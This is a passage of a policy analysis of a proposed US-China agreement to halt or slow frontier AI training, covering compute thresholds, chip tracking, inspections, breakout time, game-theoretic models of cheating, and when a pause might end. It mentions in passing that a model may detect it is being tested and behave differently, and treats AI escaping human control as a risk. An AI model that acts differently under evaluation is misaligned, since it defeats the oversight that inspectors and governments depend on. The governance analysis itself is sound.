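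Inspections came 15 years later. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe, and the negotiations succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. START took even longer, partly because it required counting weapons that both sides intended to keep. Checking that a whole class of missile has been destroyed is simpler, because finding even one afterward proves cheating.

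The Soviet Union also refused a freeze while it was far behind. When President Johnson proposed one in 1964, the United States had several times as many long-range missiles. Serious talks began five years later, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in launchers. Amodei thinks a wider American lead would make agreement easier. It might make the United States more willing to offer a deal, but the Soviet precedent suggests that it could also make China less willing to accept one.

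If the AI talks that began in September 2026 took as long as SALT I, the two presidents would sign an agreement in the spring of 2029. If they took as long as the INF talks, the signing would be in late 2032. But negotiators can move faster, as American, British and Soviet negotiators did in 1963, when they finished a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks after years of stalled talks. They did it by leaving out underground explosions, which were hard to detect from abroad. A quick agreement on AI would probably also cover only what each side could already observe.

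In several ways, AI is harder to limit than missiles were. Governments owned the missiles, so a president who agreed to freeze them could order it. But private companies build frontier AI, and an American president would need a law to hold them to most of what he promised China. The data centres that train frontier models also serve hospitals, banks and schools, whereas missiles had no civilian customers. Inspectors would therefore see trade secrets, and a halt would deprive the public of some benefits, which a freeze on missiles did not.

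AI also changes faster than missile technology did. A missile launcher counted in 1972 was still one launcher in 1977. If developers halved the computation needed to train an equally capable model each year, a fixed limit on computation would allow 32 times as much effective training after five years.

Small violations could also matter more than they did in nuclear arms control. By the 1970s each superpower had thousands of warheads, so hiding ten more would have changed little. MIRI fears that a single hidden project could produce a superintelligence, in which case an agreement could fail even if it caught nearly all cheating. A halt would require the most restraint and also the best verification, because one undetected violation could be decisive, whereas under a speed limit it might give a country a few months' advantage.

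## How could each side check that the other had slowed down?

SALT I limited missile launchers because they were the easiest thing to count, and an AI agreement could limit chips for the same reason. Training a frontier model takes chips, algorithms and data. People can copy or remember algorithms and data, but AI chips are physical objects that cost around $30,000 each, and a frontier developer needs many thousands of them, in buildings with a lot of electricity and cooling.

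Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies supply most of the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, therefore think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, even though China is building its own supply chain.

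Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100s into China. Inspectors who start with such an uncertain estimate can't be sure they have found them all.

### What MIRI would ban and what it would watch

The MIRI draft sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use:

- **Below 10<sup>22</sup>:** Anyone may train a model without asking.
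- **From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup>:** The developer hands over its code, data and plans beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10<sup>24</sup>:** Training is illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Models that predate the agreement stay in use, but developers may add no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training.

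The ban starts at roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train today's frontier models. MIRI sets the threshold that low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and in practice a training run might use half of that. Sixteen of them would then perform 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, taking about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues give one week and two years, because they assume a less precise number format that doubles the speed. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model without the required approval, but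 would need years to train a banned one.

Larger clusters are faster but also easier to find. This table uses the same speed assumptions, plus MIRI's estimates of how hard clusters of each size are to find and its timetable for bringing them under monitoring.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Can others find it? | Monitored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Yes, easily | Day 1 |
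| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | Probably | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | With difficulty | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | With great difficulty | Year 2 |

Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the main concern, because they could complete a banned training run in under a month and a foreign government might not notice them. Sales records would help more than satellite images in finding clusters of this size, since even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a supplier.

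### Satellites and surprise visits

Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a country uses to monitor others from a distance. Under the MIRI draft, each country would use its own and promise not to interfere with the other's or hide anything from them. A single H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect its substations and waste heat. Aluminium smelters also use a lot of power, so MIRI suggests visiting them to check that they haven't been turned into data centres.

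A government that suspects a violation at a site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The value of those 20 visits depends on the intelligence used to choose the sites. Suppose one of 200 suspicious buildings contains a secret cluster. Visiting 20 of them at random gives a 10% chance of finding it. If better intelligence narrows the list to 40, the chance rises to 50%.

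The draft also requires the Executive Council to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, which is a serious weakness because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever requested one.

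### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that the operator record what every chip did and inspectors check the records. The operator would then have to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a banned training run.

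Records of chip use would have to be very accurate. An H100 running at half its top speed performs 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so a banned training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about 560,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors couldn't account for 8% of them, the operator could have completed the run in the missing time. With 100,000 chips, a gap of only 0.8% would be enough.

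Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need computers that both countries trusted not to leak a company's code or a customer's data, and nobody has built these yet.

It may be easier to make the chips unsuitable for training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot only has to send out a little text to answer a user. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. The restriction would stop working if researchers found ways to train models with much less communication, which is one reason MIRI would ban research into such methods.

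Permanent on-site inspection has precedents in the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. But those inspectors are not looking at a rival's most valuable trade secrets. MIRI would also allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres. Neither government would be likely to sign without that concession, but inspectors would then see least at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

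### Why a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally good model falls by a factor of three each year. This table shows what would happen to the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations if this trend continued during a pause.

| Years after the agreement | What a 10<sup>24</sup> run is worth in today's terms | Limit needed to keep models equally weak | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10<sup>24</sup> run of today |
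|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 16 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6 days |

After a little over six years, a legal training run would produce a model as good as one trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations today. The rule on clusters would fail sooner, because after two and a half years a single H100 could do the work of 16, and inspectors can't keep track of every chip in the world.

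Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. A similar advance during a pause could make the limits out of date before anyone knew. The head of the MIRI draft's technical body could tighten them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

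### Checking on researchers

MIRI would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would find this ban harder to check, because a good idea can come from one person with a few chips. A study of the innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that about half needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is well below the size at which MIRI would monitor a cluster.

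Few people can do this work, which makes checking easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent abuse. They could also keep track of where the researchers work, and ask for an explanation if a dozen leading scientists left their jobs in the same month. Each government would also place auditors in the other country's riskiest organisations. These auditors would resemble Anthropic's embedded evaluators but report to a foreign government.

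*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help with verification and finds that they differ greatly in how soon they could be used. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work fairly easily. They could also have several employees from different parts of a company sign statements that the company is doing no banned research, though this would do little against a skilled cheat.

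Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects. Whistleblowers could receive money, or asylum for their whole family. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Employees who think a secret project might kill everyone have another reason to report it.

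For companies that admit to doing related work, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only when it found something suspicious, so that they wouldn't see the rest. But somebody would have to make sure that the system read everything and hadn't been tricked. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in every large training run on monitored chips, which would make it hard to use a secret discovery on a large scale.

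Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even at 10% the computation needed would fall by a factor of only 1.7 in five years, instead of 243. That would make a fixed limit last far longer. But Scher calls the figure speculative, and the remaining 10% might include some very good researchers.

Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, leaving few employees to interview and few potential whistleblowers. Checks on researchers work best before AI can replace them, which is a reason to begin early.

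Scher warns that governments could also misuse some of these checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A register of scientists and their employers, combined with foreign interviews and software that monitors their screens, would appeal to an authoritarian state. Protecting whistleblowers carries much less of this risk.

### What exists now

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
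|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Whether declared chips are still in place | Possible now, if the host allows it |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and signed statements | Secret projects and banned research | Possible now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the chips can't easily join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
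| Rerunning declared work | Whether the operator's records are true | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Chips that report their own location | Where chips are, without a visit | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing | One version needed up to two years of work, by a 2024 estimate |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of development. A year later, Scher and colleagues thought that security features built into chips were still two to five years away, and they knew of no significant progress since an earlier estimate.

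Neither group thinks governments have to wait for the technology, because inspectors with enough access can often do the same job. For example, an inspector can check a chip's location in person if the chip can't prove it remotely. The two countries could therefore verify a halt on large training runs fairly soon if they were willing to admit many foreign inspectors. Better technology would let them reveal less, which might make them more willing to sign an agreement.

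### Breakout time

Inspectors can only report a violation, so governments need time to respond before the cheating country reaches its goal. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to reach a forbidden capability after abandoning an agreement.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, including the United States and China, used this idea. Before the deal, Iran could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The negotiators wanted to extend that to at least a year. They limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Iran would therefore have more enrichment left to do and would do it more slowly. IAEA inspectors checked the stockpile and the centrifuges, along with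 the mines and workshops that supplied them.

An AI agreement could work the same way, with the strongest permitted model in place of the stockpile and chips in place of the centrifuges. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips. MIRI considered destroying the chips, which might leave a country needing a decade or more to rebuild the industry, but decided that monitoring could work well enough for people to keep using existing AI.

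Breakout time is much harder to calculate for AI than for nuclear weapons. Physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how far today's models are from a dangerous one. A better model can also speed up the research that leads to the next one, whereas a larger stock of uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to get from automating the work of engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes 15 months, so a pause at the halfway point would leave only three months to react.

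The Iran deal also shows that good verification doesn't guarantee that countries will stay in an agreement. IAEA inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main commitments, but the United States withdrew in 2018 anyway. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year, and its breakout time eventually fell to weeks.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause between a leading country and a follower could last. In his model, the follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, his term for fast-following. Diffusion slows as the gap between the two countries narrows.

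In a simplified version of the model, the follower starts 100 points behind. Each month it gains 3.4 points from its own research and 13.3% of the remaining gap from the leader. At first it gains almost 17 points a month, so it is six months behind at that rate. If the leader stops, the follower learns less from it each month as the gap shrinks, so catching up takes 12 months. The 12 months is not an independent finding, because Gan chose his numbers to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project.

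Suppose both countries pause but keep installing chips, perhaps to serve more customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts after two years, it has 16 times as much computing power and needs less than six months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and respond, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

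Gan then asks whether either country would want to cheat. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both race and the cheater gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

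As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. Gan's condition for cooperation is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (up to 1.5)? |
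|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. By this measure, cooperation would fail long before the end of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan had no evidence for the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. He assumes that the leader can respond immediately, that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, and that merely overtaking the frozen leader would be decisive. He describes the date as a conditional boundary and not as an estimate of how long a treaty would last. This is how it moves when one assumption changes:

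| Change | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

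The trend in this result is more convincing than the date. More chips make cheating faster, so an agreement that freezes models but lets the supply of chips grow will become harder to enforce. The countries could slow this by limiting chip production, which the MIRI draft would let its Executive Council do. That would protect the agreement but leave fewer chips for people who want to use existing AI more.

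Gan's standard for success is also low. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, a country that cheats anyway will succeed 68% of the time. That may be tolerable if success brings a temporary advantage, but not if it means a superintelligence that nobody can control. To cut the cheat's chance of success to 5%, inspectors would have to work almost eight times as fast. In the example, this would cost each country 6.7, far more than the 1.5 it gains. However, a government that feared extinction would put a much higher value on cooperation.

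Fear of a race can also weaken the deterrent, because the punishment for cheating in the model is a return to racing. In Gan's scenario where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a leader that catches the follower cheating does better to keep waiting. The follower then has no reason to believe the leader's threat to resume racing, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4. Countries that fear a race this much would need some other penalty for cheating.

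### Checking a slower pace

Unlike a halt, an agreement to slow down allows large training runs, so inspectors have to find out whether those runs are producing progress too quickly.

The countries could agree on a slowly rising ceiling on the computing power used in training runs. But if the ceiling doubled each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the effective size of the largest runs would grow sixfold each year. To hold that growth to a doubling, the ceiling would have to fall by a third each year. Inspectors would need to know how efficient each company's algorithms were, which is among companies' most closely guarded secrets.

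The two sides could instead test each other's models. Scher and Thiergart point out that each side would have to be sure that it was testing the right model, that the test revealed no secrets, and that the results were meaningful. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that neither side can look into, which helps with the first two problems, though perhaps not against a determined government. The third is harder, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Scher thinks an unexplained jump in test results could justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation.

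To check a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, such as Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would have to know what a company's newest model was working on. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than detecting whether someone is training a new model. A model that designs its successor and a model that helps a customer with software may use the same chips in much the same way, so inspectors would have to examine what the model reads and writes. They would also have to cover nearly all chips, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

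Requiring slow connections between chips would be of little use, because permitted training needs fast ones. The companies would also keep their research teams and large clusters working, so a country that decided to cheat could speed up almost immediately.

A slower pace leaves more room for error in another respect. In the simplified version of Gan's model, if the leader drops to half speed, its lead shrinks from 100 points to 37 and then stays there, because the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. The follower overtakes only if the leader drops below about a fifth of its former speed. Modest undetected cheating by the follower might therefore reduce the lead without putting the follower ahead. But if the leader later stopped completely, it would have under seven months to respond, compared with 12 at the start. A government that prefers a slower pace because a halt seems too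 drastic may also have to show foreign inspectors more of what its companies do.

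## How would a two-country agreement become global, and when would it end?

If the United States and China stopped frontier AI development, companies in other countries could continue developing it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect the next closest developer to catch up in a couple of years, but they don't know how much more progress it would then need to build superintelligence.

A slowdown of a year or two might need only two countries, because it could end before anyone else reached the frontier. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, which would need nearly every country that has large numbers of AI chips or could get them.

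Countries outside the agreement can weaken a pause even if they never catch up. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a member could secretly move banned research to a country that inspectors can't enter, and that a few leading researchers who emigrated could greatly strengthen a project abroad. Companies outside the agreement could undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their governments to leave. Members also have to pay to monitor outsiders, and each member's share is largest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members.

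### Rewards for joining and costs of staying out

PauseAI would invite every member of the United Nations to a summit. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would form a coalition and then recruit other countries. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less towards monitoring. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits but don't specify them.

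The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offers a similar bargain, in which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. But such help can be diverted to weapons. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Offering access to computing is less risky if the chips stay in the coalition's own data centres, because the coalition can then cut off a customer.

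Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines, and members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services. The chips these countries already had would wear out or become obsolete, so their computing power would shrink over time. This depends on China staying in the coalition, because it is building its own chip industry and could otherwise supply everyone else.

Citizens and companies of member countries also could not fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from 1994, when an international centre began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere.

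### Disrupting a project by force

If a country kept developing superintelligence, the coalition would usually start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, which include sabotaging the project with cyberattacks, seizing its chips and bombing its hardware.

The draft limits this by requiring a member to have credible evidence and respond proportionately. The member could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it would have to state publicly what would make it stop. Other members could not retaliate, and the Executive Council would review each action.

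An attack on a data centre could start a war, which could turn nuclear if the target country has nuclear weapons. A country that never joined the agreement would have made no promise not to retaliate. The evidence behind an attack could also be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. For example, a large cluster might only be running chatbots. A government could cite superintelligence as a pretext for attacking a rival it already wanted to weaken.

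Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would use force whether or not a clause allowed it. They think explicit rules would deter reckless projects and make abuse harder. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

Other precedents are less encouraging. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq then built up a secret nuclear programme. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. The threat of force would probably work best against weak countries, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence. Against a nuclear power, the coalition would have to rely mainly on denying it chips, which only works if the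 controls begin early.

### What middle powers could gain and contribute

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China in AI, but that middle powers can keep some control over the technology they use if they work together. The coalition also needs some of them, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each control an essential part of the chip supply chain. MIRI's proposal would let the Executive Council admit countries with this kind of leverage, so the Dutch government could ask for a seat in return for enforcing the controls.

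Other countries could contribute expertise or a neutral location. Britain and Canada have renewed a partnership to compare ways of testing frontier models and work on common security standards, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Scher and colleagues mention that the main powers could move important data centres to third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if their owner quit the agreement.

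Middle powers could gain computing power and a say in the rules. Canada has already joined a European supercomputer network to give its researchers access to machines the country could not build alone, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The Canadian government has also suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate AI models internationally. It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but can't force them to act.

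In September, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the initiative, and those that joined included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain did not sign, but it plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

In November France led another declaration, which Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. It promises shared information about risks and early warnings of serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a Canadian law professor, told Global News that such agreements fail without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

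These governments may also find a halt harder to accept than their statements suggest. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, and a halt would stop Cohere from training a model to match those of the leading American companies. The two leading countries would have to offer something in exchange, such as access to their existing models.

### What the United Nations did in 2026

In July, a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly had created the year before published its preliminary report. It describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

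Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has an equal seat. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. If most governments want capacity-building, access to computing may attract more of them to a coalition than warnings about superintelligence would.

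The co-chairs reported in September that countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. China's ambassador also called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). But White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Trump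 had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow*. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed that week's calls for pacing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions.

In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported 42. The draft supports the panel and the Dialogue, warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states, and leaves out military AI. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to the Russian news agency TASS. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

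The vote is weak evidence of how many countries would support limits on AI, because the draft would not limit training and the EU objected to it two months after joining the call to control frontier models.

### Three treaties that spread

Nearly every country has joined the NPT, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
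|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | The United States and the Soviet Union, with a joint draft | The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries | The United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks |
| What brought in the rest | Civilian nuclear help, a promise to pursue disarmament, and pressure from allies | Trade bans on outsiders; money and extra time for poorer countries | Equal rules for all members, and limits on trade in chemicals with outsiders |
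| Negotiation | About 3 years (1965–68) | 9 months (1986–87) | About 12 years (1980–92) |
| From signing to taking effect | 20 months | 15 months | 4 years and 3 months |
| Compliance | Mostly good, but Iraq and Libya had secret programmes and North Korea built weapons | Very good; members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

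The NPT most resembles MIRI's plan, because two rival superpowers wrote the rules and then recruited everyone else. The treaty has probably been a success, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. But it lets five countries keep their weapons and requires the other members to go without, which many of them resent. MIRI's training ban would apply equally to the United States and China, although those two would start with all the votes on the Executive Council.

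Important countries also took much longer to join the NPT than the table suggests. Japan ratified it in 1976, and France and China joined only in 1992, so for decades the treaty lacked some of the countries best able to undermine it.

The Montreal Protocol was much faster, partly because the chemical industry could sell substitutes. Companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable AI model. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. A secret training run would leave no such trace in the atmosphere.

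Even the Montreal Protocol took about two years from the start of negotiations to take effect. MIRI expects the next AI developer to need the same amount of time to catch up. The NPT took about four and a half years, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 17. If the computation needed to train an equally good model keeps falling threefold each year, a limit on training computation proposed at the start of talks would be 10 times looser when it took effect on the Montreal timetable, and about 150 times looser on the NPT timetable.

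An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay by taking effect before most countries had ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, provided those countries accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. By contrast, the treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, several of which have refused, so it still isn't in force 30 years after it opened for signature. An AI agreement could take effect once the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries had ratified it, and those countries could apply export controls even earlier.

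### What would have to change before a pause ended?

OpenAI decided alone when to end its pauses, but countries in an agreement would have to decide together. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) points out that researchers have paid little attention to when such an agreement should end. None of the earlier treaties he examined, on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, specified what its members would have to achieve before they could end it. They mostly set out how an unhappy member could leave.

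The conditions for ending a pause depend on what it was meant to prevent. The possible conditions in this table come from Finke's paper.

| Danger | Possible condition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Developers can prove that a model is safe, or fully explain how it produces its answers | Many developers consider proof unrealistic, and nobody has agreed on what a full explanation requires |
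| People misuse AI to cause a catastrophe | A capable model withstands paid attackers for a fixed time | The public will make far more attempts than the testers |
| AI causes mass unemployment or other upheaval | Every member publishes a plan for dealing with it | A plan may not work |
| Competition makes developers careless | Members set up one global AI project | It could become very powerful, and a country whose participation was essential could prevent the pause from ending |

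In one set of misuse tests that Finke describes, attackers spent 3,000 hours on a protected model and none got harmful answers to all ten forbidden questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If passing the private test had been the condition for lifting the limits, they would have been lifted too early.

Members could instead wait until existing AI had stopped causing serious incidents. Finke considers this weak evidence that stronger models would be safe. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause incidents on purpose.

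### Who decides?

Finke imagines the NATO countries and China signing a limit on training computation. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover loss of control, misuse and social upheaval. The members would have to accept these conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. He wants the members to have the final say because the organisation might otherwise set conditions that were too strict or too lax for them.

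This gives the country most eager to resume a lot of power, because it could reject every condition and extension until the agreement ran out. MIRI's draft instead lasts indefinitely, and the Executive Council can relax it only by consensus, so the most cautious council member could keep the pause going for as long as it liked. Finke's version would be easier to sign, but someone who fears extinction should prefer MIRI's. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide if unanimity seemed too unlikely, but the members would then have to agree on who belonged to the group.

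The two proposals also differ on how a single country could leave. Finke would require four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long and members might need to respond if an outsider started building one. He would not allow withdrawal if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, so a wider coalition would make the agreement harder to leave. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

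### A year or two, or decades

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. Scher and colleagues set a higher standard for lifting a halt. They suggest waiting for several things:

- Alignment researchers have a record, lasting years, of solving the problems they work on.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and keep dangerous models from spreading.
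- A single AI project proceeds cautiously under global monitoring.

Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Meeting the first condition would take more than a year or two even if everything went well. The second could take much longer, since experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would probably be safe or probably kill everyone.

The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and how much researchers can learn from today's models. Scher and colleagues also doubt that AI systems could take over alignment research and solve the problem quickly, because early ones may not be trustworthy or clever enough. They accept that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk, but they want an agreement that could last longer if five years proved too short.

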